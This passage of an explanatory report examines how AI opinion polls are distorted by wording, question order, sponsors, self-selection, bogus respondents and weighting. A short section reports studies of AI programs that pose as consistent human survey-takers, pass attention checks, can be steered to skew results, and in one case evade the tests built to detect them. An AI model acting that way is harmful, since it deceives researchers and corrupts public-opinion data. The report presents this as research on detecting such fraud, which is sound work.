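| Who counts | Anyone who brought up uncontrollable or misaligned AI, or extinction | Anyone at least somewhat concerned |

Nobody should subtract one figure from the other, or conclude that 93% of Claude users are unconcerned.

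The figures on job loss are somewhat more comparable, because Anthropic surveyed Americans at about the same time as it conducted its interviews. In the survey, which listed possible harms, 64% were worried about job loss. In the interviews, 24.6% of North Americans brought up jobs or the economy. Part of the gap arises because the survey covered the public and the interviews covered AI users, but even among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried. The survey's list of harms probably explains much of the rest. Similarly, 46% of these daily users worried about depending on AI for thinking, while 16.3% of all interviewees mentioned losing mental skills.

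Earlier surveys had asked open-ended questions about extinction itself. According to Rethink Priorities, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI. Rethink Priorities put a similar question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42% and pandemics with 37%. Asteroids and other cosmic events, at 25%, also ranked well above AI.

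When YouGov offered the British public a list of causes in 2023, 17% picked AI. People picked only about two causes on average from that list, whereas nearly everybody in the open survey named three. Picking fewer causes should have lowered the YouGov figure, so the list seems to have raised the share choosing AI in particular. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI by themselves but find the danger plausible once they see it listed, or that they may think of it but leave it out of an open answer for fear of looking silly.

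If people left AI out of their open answer because they hadn't thought of it, their closed answer may be a non-attitude or a quick reaction to a new idea. If they left it out because they were embarrassed, the open answer understates what they believe. Researchers could find out which by asking the open question first and then privately asking those who left AI out whether they had thought of it.

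When a question asks only for a top three, people may leave AI out even if they take the risk seriously. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%.

### What people mean by truthfulness

The PRISM survey asked the same people to write instructions for an AI model and to rate how important various qualities were, so the two kinds of answer can be compared. The written question asked for two to five sentences on how the model should always behave, including anything it should avoid. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that 49% of the answers asked for truthfulness. No other value came up in more than 23%, and 21% asked the model to keep people safe from harm. On the rating scales, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu,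 2026) reports averages of 88.7 out of 100 for factual answers and 80.5 for safety. So most people rated safety highly, but few mentioned it when they had only about 40 words. Some may have left it out because they took it for granted.

Most of those who asked for truth simply wanted the model to be "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained themselves wanted different things:

- Some wanted the model to present all sides so that they could decide for themselves.
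- Others wanted reliable sources, preferably ones that reflect expert consensus.
- A smaller group appealed to science, peer review or fact-checking.
- Some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular, and objected to censorship or political correctness.

People can agree that a model should be "truthful" and still want different answers from it, so it can't always satisfy all of them. One PRISM participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda. A developer who follows expert consensus will disappoint this person, while one who gives every side equal space will disappoint people who asked for consensus.

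Many people also asked the model to admit when it is unsure. This is easier to turn into a requirement, because a tester can ask questions that have no known answer and count how often the model invents one. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with some of the same participants, puts admitting uncertainty, factual truth and not lying in three separate groups. Separating factual truth from not lying is useful because a model that repeats an outdated figure gets a fact wrong without deceiving anybody.

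Other wishes conflicted. Of the 11% who mentioned limits on what a model may say or do, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them. Anthropic found that 11.7% complained of too much restriction, but a question about concerns gives people who are content with the limits no reason to mention them. Of the 15% who discussed whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Some people expressed conditional wishes that a scale from 0 to 100 can't record, such as that a model should never sound human unless the user asks.

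Specific written requests can also predict behaviour better than ratings of broad qualities. Chen and colleagues found that people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when they scored responses. Their ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and creativity didn't predict how much weight they gave length.

### What people picture when they read "AI"

Closed polls rely on respondents having roughly the same thing in mind when they see the word "AI". Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a small test of this by a company that uses AI to conduct interviews. In October 2025, the company asked 500 American adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked respondents what they had been picturing.

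Most participants had thought of chatbots such as ChatGPT, others of virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools. Some had imagined a future technology unlike anything they used. These differences matter particularly for safety questions, because a person thinking of a fitness tracker may see little need for an off switch, but might answer differently about an agent that can empty a bank account.

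Second Raven puts more weight on another difference. Of the people who considered only AI's effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits and 10% disagreed. Of the 36% who also considered society, 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed. The company concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about, and predicts that opinion will turn against AI as more people consider its effects on society. If the second group grew from 36% to 60% and both groups kept their views, overall agreement would fall from about 50% to 43%.

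But people sorted themselves into these groups. Someone who already dislikes AI may think of job losses because of that dislike, and someone who has just given a favourable answer may look for a personal example to justify it. Second Raven also has a commercial reason to find fault with ordinary polls, since it recommends the kind of interview it conducts. To show that how people think about AI changes their answers, it would have had to randomly assign half of them to consider their own lives and half to consider society before they saw the question.

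## Experiments on wording, order and answer options

In a *split-sample experiment*, a pollster writes two versions of a question, a computer picks one at random for each respondent, and the pollster compares the answers. The two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, dislike of AI and every other trait, measured or not. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording must be the cause.

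Suppose a pollster asks 500 people whether the law should require a stop control on AI agents that pay invoices, and 62% say yes. Another 500 first read that fraudsters have tricked such agents into paying fake invoices, and 74% say yes. The extra sentence seems to have added 12 points. The margin of error on this difference is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 500) = 0.057

or 5.7 points. The 95% *confidence interval*, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, therefore runs from 6.3 to 17.7 points. It excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Had the difference been 3 points, the pollster couldn't have told a small effect from none. Getting the margin down to 3 points takes about 2,100 people per version, more than any of the experiments below had.

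The experiment doesn't show which version is better. The sentence about fake invoices gives people relevant information, so 74% may be closer to their considered preference, unless such fraud is so rare that the sentence misleads them.

### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

People who are tired or unsure tend to agree with whatever a statement proposes, because agreeing is quicker and more polite than objecting. This tendency, called acquiescence, inflates support for the proposal. Researchers can check for it by presenting both a statement and its opposite.

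*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey that allows such a check. The 1,099 American adults surveyed rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" averaged 4.90, and the same statement with "oppose" in place of "support" averaged 3.40. Perfectly consistent respondents would have averaged 8 − 4.90 = 3.10 on the second statement. If acquiescence explains the extra 0.30 and affected both statements equally, it raised each average by about 0.15.

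The correction is too small to change the conclusion, since the corrected average of 4.75 is still above the midpoint of 4. But everyone rated both statements, so some people may have adjusted their answers to avoid contradicting themselves. Giving each statement to a different random half of the respondents would have prevented this.

To score support for a slowdown, Bullock and colleagues reversed the "oppose" ratings and averaged them with ratings of two supportive statements, one of them about public campaigns. Reversing one of the three statements cancels most of the acquiescence and leaves about 0.05. Their score for banning advanced AI doesn't cancel any, because all three of its statements begin with "I support". Agreeing with the statements in their measure of perceived risk also always raises the score, so people who agree with everything will seem both frightened of AI and keen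 to ban it. This probably exaggerates the link between perceived risk and support for a ban only slightly, since the correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.60 between perceived risk and the better-balanced slowdown score.

People can also sincerely agree with two statements that sound opposed. *Appendix B*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the questions and results of a survey of 2,000 Americans that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. About half of one group agreed that the US should invest more in military AI even if this worsened an arms race with China. About half of the same group agreed that the US should work hard to cooperate with China even at the cost of some American advantages. Unless nearly everyone who was neutral or unsure about one policy supported the other, many people agreed with both. Some may simply tend to agree with whatever statement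 they are given, but the two policies are compatible, because a government can invest in military AI and negotiate at the same time.

Campaigners sometimes write statements that hardly anyone could reject. The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters* reports a poll for the advocacy group Working Families Power, in which 73% agreed that AI should work for working people, "not just make billionaires richer". The opposite view probably has few sincere supporters, so it is surprising that 27% didn't agree.

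A made-up item in a questionnaire can identify respondents who say yes too easily. Blue Rose Research's *Broad AI usage questions with June 2025 pulse point* includes an invented product, "Clarity by Axiom AI", in a list of AI services that respondents might have used. If 5% of respondents tick it, the figures for real but obscure services are probably too high as well.

### Background texts and human-sounding language

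One-sided background information reminds respondents of some considerations and leaves out others. In the GovAI survey, all respondents read that the US and China were spending billions on an "AI arms race". A random quarter then saw the two statements about China immediately. Each of the others first read either a call to stay ahead of China, a warning of accidental war that quoted Elon Musk, or a similar warning with a more hopeful quotation from Stephen Hawking.

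None of these texts changed the share who agreed with either statement by more than about 3 points, and the margin of error on each difference was about 6 points. The largest difference was in disagreement with more military investment, which was 20% among those who read the Musk text and 14% among those who read no extra text. But measuring both agreement and disagreement for three texts and two statements gives 12 comparisons. Even if no text had any effect, the chance of at least one difference this large would be roughly 13%.

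In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the common criticism that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films on Netflix. One version of the language model articles said that nobody fully understood "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them".

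The human-sounding language made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues looked at 13 outcomes, including whether people expected humans to lose control of AI and whether they trusted safety testing. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well "no effect" and "some effect" predict the data and so can provide evidence that an effect is absent. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured "no effect" for 12 outcomes and was inconclusive for one. The evidence was weaker for language models alone. It favoured "no effect" for seven outcomes, was inconclusive for five and weakly suggested an effect on whether people thought AI would match human teachers. Hou and colleagues add that such language might still change opinions gradually, over months of exposure.

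Hou and colleagues had a fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and compared their answers before and after reading. This group did become more negative about AI's impact on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if a change had occurred than if none had. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but that result is less secure because the questions on it were different before and after, which may account for some of the change. The same problem affects the result on losing control of AI, which was inconclusive. It doesn't affect the comparison between human-sounding and plain articles, because those groups answered identical questions.

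### Loaded words

A word can change what people think a question is about. The GovAI survey asked people which of ten technologies used "artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", with each random group seeing one of the four terms. Only 36% thought that Google Search used artificial intelligence, while 52% thought it used automation. But 84% agreed that "AI" requires careful management, and 82% agreed that "robots" do. Almost everyone who had an opinion agreed with either version, so the choice of word could make little difference.

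Some words also bring politics into a question. For the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), the firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,978 registered voters on behalf of TechNet, a network of technology executives. In one group of 958, 64% agreed that individual states should not control AI development for the rest of the country. The other 1,020 read about "large states like California or Texas" instead, and 60% agreed. The drop in agreement could be chance, but disagreement rose from 17% to 23%, which chance would not easily produce if Morning Consult split the sample at random. Perhaps disagreement rose because most voters would trust one of those two states.

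### Question order

Earlier questions influence answers to later ones, much as background texts do. In the TechNet poll, 71% of respondents chose a single national policy on AI over 50 state policies. They then answered twelve more questions, most of which presented arguments against leaving AI to the states. When they were given the original choice again, 75% chose the national policy. TechNet's press release *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025) used the 75% figure in its headline.

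A gain of four points is surprisingly small after so much persuasion, but the first answer was not a clean baseline. Before giving it, people had already read about China winning the race and rated a statement in favour of a single national standard. There was also no control group that answered the question twice without the arguments in between.

The randomised experiment by Austin and colleagues provides better evidence. In it, an AI interview before the closed questions shifted answers about immigration but not about tariffs. Order effects are hard to predict, so many pollsters randomise the order. Randomising doesn't remove the effects, but it stops one order from biasing the whole result.

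### Missing answers and the Moral Machine

The TechNet poll's question on national versus state policies had no "don't know" option. On the AI policy questions that had one, up to 22% of people chose it. When asked whether a single national standard was important, 69% agreed, 12% disagreed and 19% didn't know. In the forced choice, the majority was about the same size, at 71%, but the minority was 29%. Forcing people to choose may have made the opposition look more than twice as large, though the wordings also differed.

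The best-known dispute about a missing option concerns self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, described a website where visitors had to choose between two outcomes for a car with failed brakes, such as killing an old pedestrian or a young one. The site gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors spared the young more often than the old by 49 percentage points, and also tended to favour women and people of high social status.

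Visitors to the Moral Machine website couldn't answer that a self-driving car should ignore people's age, sex or status. In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in their own studies, and most people chose it. Bigman and Gray concluded that the apparent preference for inequality came from the forced choice.

Awad and colleagues published a reply defending their approach. There is a good case for forcing a choice. When the brakes fail, the car will hit somebody, and "treat everyone equally" doesn't specify whom. That answer also makes the respondent look fair. People who are indifferent to age should choose the young about half the time, so their answers alone can't create an overall preference for the young.

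The two findings are compatible. Suppose 51% of people want equal treatment and choose at random when they can't say so, while the other 49% always spare the young. The young will then survive in 74.5% of cases and the old in 25.5%, a difference of exactly 49 points, even though a majority wants the car to ignore age. The Moral Machine shows which way people lean if a car has to take age into account, not whether they want it to. An engineer who treated the result as a requirement might build in something that most people reject.

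### Reworded questions about a pause and extinction

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities reworded several questions from polls by YouGov and Monmouth University and put them to a new sample, so differences in the results may not come from the wording. For example, Monmouth had found 55% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 41% against. Three months later, with very similar wording, Rethink Priorities found 70% in favour and 21% against among respondents recruited on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

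Rethink Priorities also found 7 to 10 points less support for a pause on AI research than YouGov had, but something other than wording could easily explain the gap. In every version, at least twice as many people supported a pause as opposed it.

The results on benefit and harm differed much more. In Monmouth's poll, 9% expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% more harm than good, and 46% about equal amounts. Rethink Priorities found 48%, 31% and 19%. It had offered finer gradations, which probably led fewer people to choose the middle option. But that can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have raised the share expecting more harm, which fell by 10 points. Monmouth had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which sounds more threatening than everyday uses such as spam filters.

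For questions about extinction, the time limit matters most. YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a time limit, and 44% considered it at least somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities found that 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The same people answered both Rethink Priorities questions, so the rise comes from the longer period. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction in 2300 would count towards YouGov's 44% but towards neither of Rethink Priorities' figures.

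Some forecasts depend less on the time limit. In the GovAI survey, 21% to 22% of people agreed that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, whether their randomly assigned time limit was 10, 20 or 50 years. With no time limit, 27% agreed.

Agree/disagree statements with vague time limits produce high agreement. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports a poll co-sponsored by Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI rules. Between 60% and 65% of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio agreed that AI "could eventually" pose a risk to humanity's survival. This result is of little use to a legislator deciding what to do before the next election.

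"Concern" is also ambiguous. In YouGov's poll, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. They may have thought this likely, thought it terrible or often worried about it. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72% said only a little or not at all.

### Answers people are embarrassed to give

People sometimes give the answer that makes them look good, which researchers call *social desirability bias*. When asked about extinction, they might understate their fear of AI to avoid seeming unhinged, or overstate it to avoid seeming naive.

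Rethink Priorities tried to detect whether respondents were hiding their own fear by asking what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. Someone doing so would have no reason to hide what they think others believe. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, both above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Some respondents may have been holding back, or people may overestimate how worried others are. Rethink Priorities says its data can't separate the two explanations.

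A *list experiment* would be a better test. A random half of respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "AI will probably wipe out humanity". Everybody reports only how many statements they believe, so nobody has to admit believing the added one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.15, about 15% of people believe the added statement.

### The dispute over Blue Rose's poll

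Sponsors can use these effects to their advantage. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research, which tests political messages for Democrats, asked 6,594 Americans what the government's priority should be as AI grows. Its slides, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), report that 58% chose helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". Another 20% chose incentives for tech companies to keep America ahead, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs", and 22% weren't sure.

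The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy institute in Washington, attacked the whole report in *Polling as Propaganda*. ITIF called the choice a false one, arguing that workers can gain without tech companies losing, since new technology has tended to raise living standards broadly. It also accused Blue Rose of priming people with talk of a "rigged" economy, burying its most balanced result and testing a campaign advert containing a baseless claim that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

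ITIF is right that the choice is unbalanced, because companies would lose some of their profits under one option and Americans would lose their jobs under the other. If helping workers had meant higher taxes, or the incentives had brought cheaper medicines, the result might have been much closer. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* made the imbalance worse by quoting the downside of helping tech companies in full and leaving out the downside of helping workers.

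The claim that respondents were primed is weaker. The "rigged" question comes from a different survey, in December 2025, and it also offered the opposing statement that things in America are "mostly fair for everyone". The line about technology being used to "stack the deck" is in Blue Rose's commentary on its slides, not in a question. But Blue Rose doesn't show what came just before the March question, so something else could have primed respondents.

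ITIF was also selective. It complains that Blue Rose buried a nearly even split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. But it doesn't mention another question on the same slide, about AI's long-term impact on society, on which 18% were optimistic, 39% pessimistic and 29% unsure. The two questions differ in subject and apparently in their answer options, so neither gives the true share of optimists.

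Blue Rose Research says its findings show that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, and that debates about the details of regulation miss the point. It also openly reports which videos increase support for Democrats. It makes sense for a campaign to test the choice as its candidates would put it, but the resulting 58% measures how well a message works, and a minister shouldn't quote it as support for a policy.

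ITIF, the critic, also has a position to defend. It argues that living costs won't fall without higher productivity, which "necessarily means that technology eliminates some jobs". It also wants governments to do much more for workers who lose their jobs to technology, so the two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Blue Rose could settle much of the dispute by giving a random half of its next sample the same options without the two "even if" clauses.

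### Opposite majorities on state AI laws

The technology industry's polls lean in the opposite direction. In November 2025, while Congress considered barring states from regulating AI, TechNet found a 71% to 75% majority for a single national policy. The same week, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reported that 57% of voters opposed blocking state rules and 19% supported it. The institute, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, commissioned its poll from YouGov.

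Both results could be accurate. A voter who wants one strict federal law, and wants to keep state laws until it exists, would choose "national" in TechNet's poll and "oppose" in the Institute for Family Studies' poll. TechNet didn't mention that a national policy might cancel existing protections. The institute asked about adding the measure to a military spending bill (*Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1*), and some people would oppose that whatever the measure was.

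Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, told poll respondents that Republicans wanted the measure and Democrats opposed it, and then gave the Democrats' argument. Because the poll named the parties, respondents could answer without having any view on AI.

A sponsor's summary can distort the result further. In the TechNet poll, 68% agreed that state and local authorities may lack the expertise to find security vulnerabilities and "should not set national security standards" for AI. The summary of findings omits the word "national". Few people expect local authorities to set national security standards, but many might want their state to set security standards for the AI its hospitals use.

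### Findings that survive rewording

Surveys using different methods found similar support for the view that AI is moving too fast. In late January 2026, 57% of respondents in an online panel surveyed by Blue Rose Research said AI was advancing too fast. In the same week, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. Fox's pollsters drew their sample at random from a voter file and conducted most of the interviews by phone. Any embarrassment about giving this answer to a live interviewer rather than a website hardly affected the result.

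A preference for protecting people over promoting innovation also holds under different wording. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll in which most voters put the public interest ahead of innovation, although the question, unlike Blue Rose's, didn't mention profits or lost jobs. Majorities or pluralities have also supported a pause under several wordings, though their size varies.

There is no reliable percentage for how many people expect extinction, think AI will do more good than harm, or want states to give up their own AI laws. A change of wording, time limit or sample can turn a minority into a majority on these questions.

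None of the robust findings is about how an AI system should behave. The closest is the 86% support for a guaranteed off switch, but that figure comes from a single question wording, written by a group that campaigns for regulation. A split-sample experiment could measure how much support remains when respondents are told who would control the switch, or when the question omits the word "guaranteed".

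## Who answers and who is missing

A split-sample experiment measures how wording affects the people who take part. It can't show what people who ignored the invitation or never got one would have said. Anthropic's 80,508 interviews, for example, include only Claude users who accepted the invitation. A large number of answers doesn't make up for the missing people, as the Literary Digest's 2.4 million ballots showed.

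### Why size doesn't cure selection

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error in a survey's average is always the product of three numbers:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population that answered. *σ* is the spread of opinion, measured by its standard deviation, and is at most 0.5 for a yes/no question. *ρ* is the correlation between holding the opinion and answering the survey, and is zero if people who hold the opinion are as likely to answer as everyone else.

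Suppose a company has ten users, and five of them worry about losing control of AI. Four users answer its survey, including three who worry, so the survey reports 75%, which is 25 points too high. The correlation between worrying and answering is 0.41, the middle term is √(0.6 / 0.4) = 1.22, and the standard deviation of worry is 0.5, so the formula gives the same error, 0.41 × 1.22 × 0.5 = 0.25. The formula follows from algebra and holds for any simple average if people answer truthfully.

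If the 80,508 interviewees are used to represent all AI users, and we assume a billion users and a correlation of 0.005, the middle term is 111. If half of all users hold some opinion, the estimate of its share will be off by 0.005 × 111 × 0.5, or about 28 percentage points. Meng converts such errors into an *effective sample size*, the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate on average. It is roughly *f* / (1 − *f*) divided by *ρ*². For the 80,508 volunteers, that is 0.0000805 / 0.000025 = 3.2, or about three people.

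The correlation in this example is assumed, and nobody has measured it for these interviews. It is a harsher assumption than it sounds, because when so small a share of the population answers, a correlation of 0.005 means that people with the opinion were 3.5 times as likely to take part as people without it. A difference that large is conceivable for enthusiasm about Claude but seems too large for worry about fake citations. If people with the opinion were only 10% more likely to take part, the interviews would be off by 2.4 percentage points, which would make them about as accurate as a random sample of 440 people.

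Meng took the correlation of 0.005 from the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's voters were slightly less likely than other people to report their choice in a large survey. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as answers from a random sample of 400. Meng could calculate the correlation because officials later counted the votes. It can't be calculated from a survey's answers alone, because they come only from people who responded. Anthropic could estimate the correlation for its own customers by picking 500 account holders at random, following up with them and paying them until nearly all had replied, and comparing their answers with those of volunteers.

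Random sampling works because chance decides who takes part, so the correlation is zero on average and typically about 0.00003 in a population of a billion. It can be much larger when people decide for themselves. As *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, points out, a sample of 99% of the population would be almost exactly right even if it were somewhat biased, which makes people trust any sample that looks big. But 80,508 people out of a billion is only 0.008%. Meng warns that more data can make us surer of a wrong answer. The usual formula, for example, would give these interviews a margin of error of 0.35 points, which doesn't account for bias from who chose to take part.

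### Respondents who say yes to everything

Pollsters can't assume that people on opt-in panels answer truthfully. Anyone can sign up and collect a small reward for each survey, so some people, whom pollsters call *bogus respondents*, click through as many as they can.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a test from the summer of 2021 in which Pew gave one questionnaire to 29,937 American adults. About 5,000 each came from three opt-in sources and three panels that recruit by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. On 28 results that Pew checked against official figures, after the same weighting, the opt-in samples were wrong by 5.8 points on average and the panels by 2.6. The opt-in error was about 11 points for adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults.

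Bogus respondents seem to have caused much of this. In the opt-in samples, 8% of people answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 questions on unrelated topics such as high blood pressure and workers' compensation, compared with 1% to 2% in the random panels. But the random panels overstated turnout at the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the actual figure. People who agree to join a panel by post are apparently more civic-minded than those who don't, and they may also think better of government bodies that test AI.

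Respondents who say yes to everything distort estimates of rare opinions much more than estimates of common ones. If 8% of respondents do this, a law that 80% of people want will appear to have 82% support, while an opinion that 2% hold will appear to have 10%. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* gives an example. In an opt-in poll in December 2023, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel a month later, 3% agreed. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

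This matters for AI polls because many of them use such panels. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* notes that YouGov, which conducted Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans, builds its samples from an opt-in panel. The survey's large majorities are probably sound in this respect, but its figures on small groups are less reliable, such as those on the 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home. Anthropic found that this group was disproportionately young, male and college-educated. In another opt-in sample, questions designed to catch bogus respondents also flagged young people, men and graduates unusually often. This may be a coincidence, and nobody has shown that YouGov's panel has the same problem. Adding an invented chatbot to the list of products, as Blue Rose Research did, would help to check whether it does.

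That test comes from *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), which surveyed 11,114 people in November 2024 and compared three ways of removing bogus respondents. One was to ask about things that almost certainly never happened. For example, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920. Removing the 18% of the sample who were caught by at least one of four such questions cut the share who said yes to 10 or more of 15 ordinary questions from 7% to 1%. But the share who gave problem answers to an open question, such as gibberish, fell only from 12% to 7%. A commercial screening service did about as well overall, though it would have rejected nearly half of the sample.

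Pollsters can also keep only people whose name and address match a record of registered voters. This raised the share of yes-sayers to 12%, because most of the people it removed were genuine respondents. Those who refused to give their details were much less likely to say yes to everything than those who agreed to give them. In a survey about AI, this method would remove people who dislike handing over personal data, who may well have distinctive views about AI companies.

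### Programs that take surveys

A survey respondent may be an AI program. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) describes one that Westwood built to fill in online surveys while playing a character whose age, income and earlier answers stay consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which pollsters use to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood could also instruct it to push a poll towards a chosen result.

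This showed that programs can escape detection, but not that they commonly do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that a program would also have to keep up an account on a panel that verifies identities and watches for odd behaviour over time. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. A study that Prolific paid for, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, found signs of AI in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that outsiders can't check Prolific's detection tool.

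Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide better evidence because they also tested 211 people who took the survey in person. Only 2.4% of these people failed at least one of the five most effective tests. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, between 8% and 15% on four other platforms, about 20% on a panel run by the survey firm Qualtrics and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The platform rates are rough, since each sample had only 76 to 205 respondents, and some of those who failed may have been humans pasting in text.

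The suspected programs changed a result about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people surveyed in person. Once the researchers removed the suspicious responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the in-person average. The raw data would have made people seem more relaxed about AI than they are.

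The tests caught every program whose designers hadn't seen them. One designer with full knowledge of the tests built a program that escaped detection, but running it cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1. Falling AI prices could eliminate that loss.

People using chatbots may be the larger problem for studies that rely on written answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove they used AI, but it should worry anyone who wants people to say in their own words how AI should behave. Older kinds of fraud persist too. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that a researcher named Litman traced many apparent bots to people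 abroad who knew little English and took surveys for money.

Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's head of methods, argues in a Pew *Q&A* that random recruitment largely removes the incentive to cheat. Nobody can volunteer for Pew's panel, and each member has only one account. Members take fewer than two surveys a month, for an average of $11 per survey, so a cheat would earn about $22 a month. Kennedy estimates that someone with a handful of AI accounts could earn $30,000 on opt-in sites. Pew has an interest in this argument because it runs a random panel, but the argument is convincing. A member could still ask a chatbot for help with an answer, but that would spoil one response rather than hundreds. Kennedy also concedes that opt-in polls may give similar results when they only measure what all adults think about a topic.

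### What weighting can repair

Weighting, which pollsters use to correct for errors in a panel, can leave most of the bias in place. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) tested many weighting procedures on opt-in samples of up to 8,000 people and compared the results with 24 official figures. The average bias was 8.4 points without weights and 6 points under the best procedure, a reduction of about 30%.

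Weighting corrects the mix of people in a sample, but it doesn't help when people who take surveys think differently from similar people who don't. It can also increase the effect of bogus answers. If a panel has too few young men, everyone who claims to be one gets extra weight, including a 45-year-old who said he was 22 to get into more surveys.

Weights also cannot represent people who had no chance to answer. Anthropic describes its American survey as covering internet users aged 16 and over, but weighted it to match all residents of that age by state, age, gender, education and race. A retired farmer who never goes online is therefore represented by demographically similar people who do. The 80,508 interviews can hardly be weighted properly, because no census counts AI users by country, age group and occupation.

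### Users, researchers and everyone else

Asking different groups the same question shows which findings depend on who answers. Anthropic compared Americans who use AI at work every day with people who never use it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI systems that could perceive and feel things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, using some questions that the UK's Office for National Statistics had asked the British public a year earlier.

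| Statement | People closer to AI | Comparison group | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI taking jobs | Daily users at work: 54% | Non-users: 70% | Anthropic |
| Worried that people will depend on AI to think | Daily users at work: 46% | Non-users: 62% | Anthropic |
| Government should have a role in AI | Daily users at work and home: 74% | All Americans: 71% | Anthropic |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | Researchers: 9% | UK public: 28% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
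| AI couldn't improve people's lives | Researchers: under 1% | UK public: 36% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Developers should never build AI that can feel | Researchers: 17% | US public: 41% | Dreksler and colleagues |
| Governments should regulate such AI now | Researchers: 41% | US public: 66% | Dreksler and colleagues |

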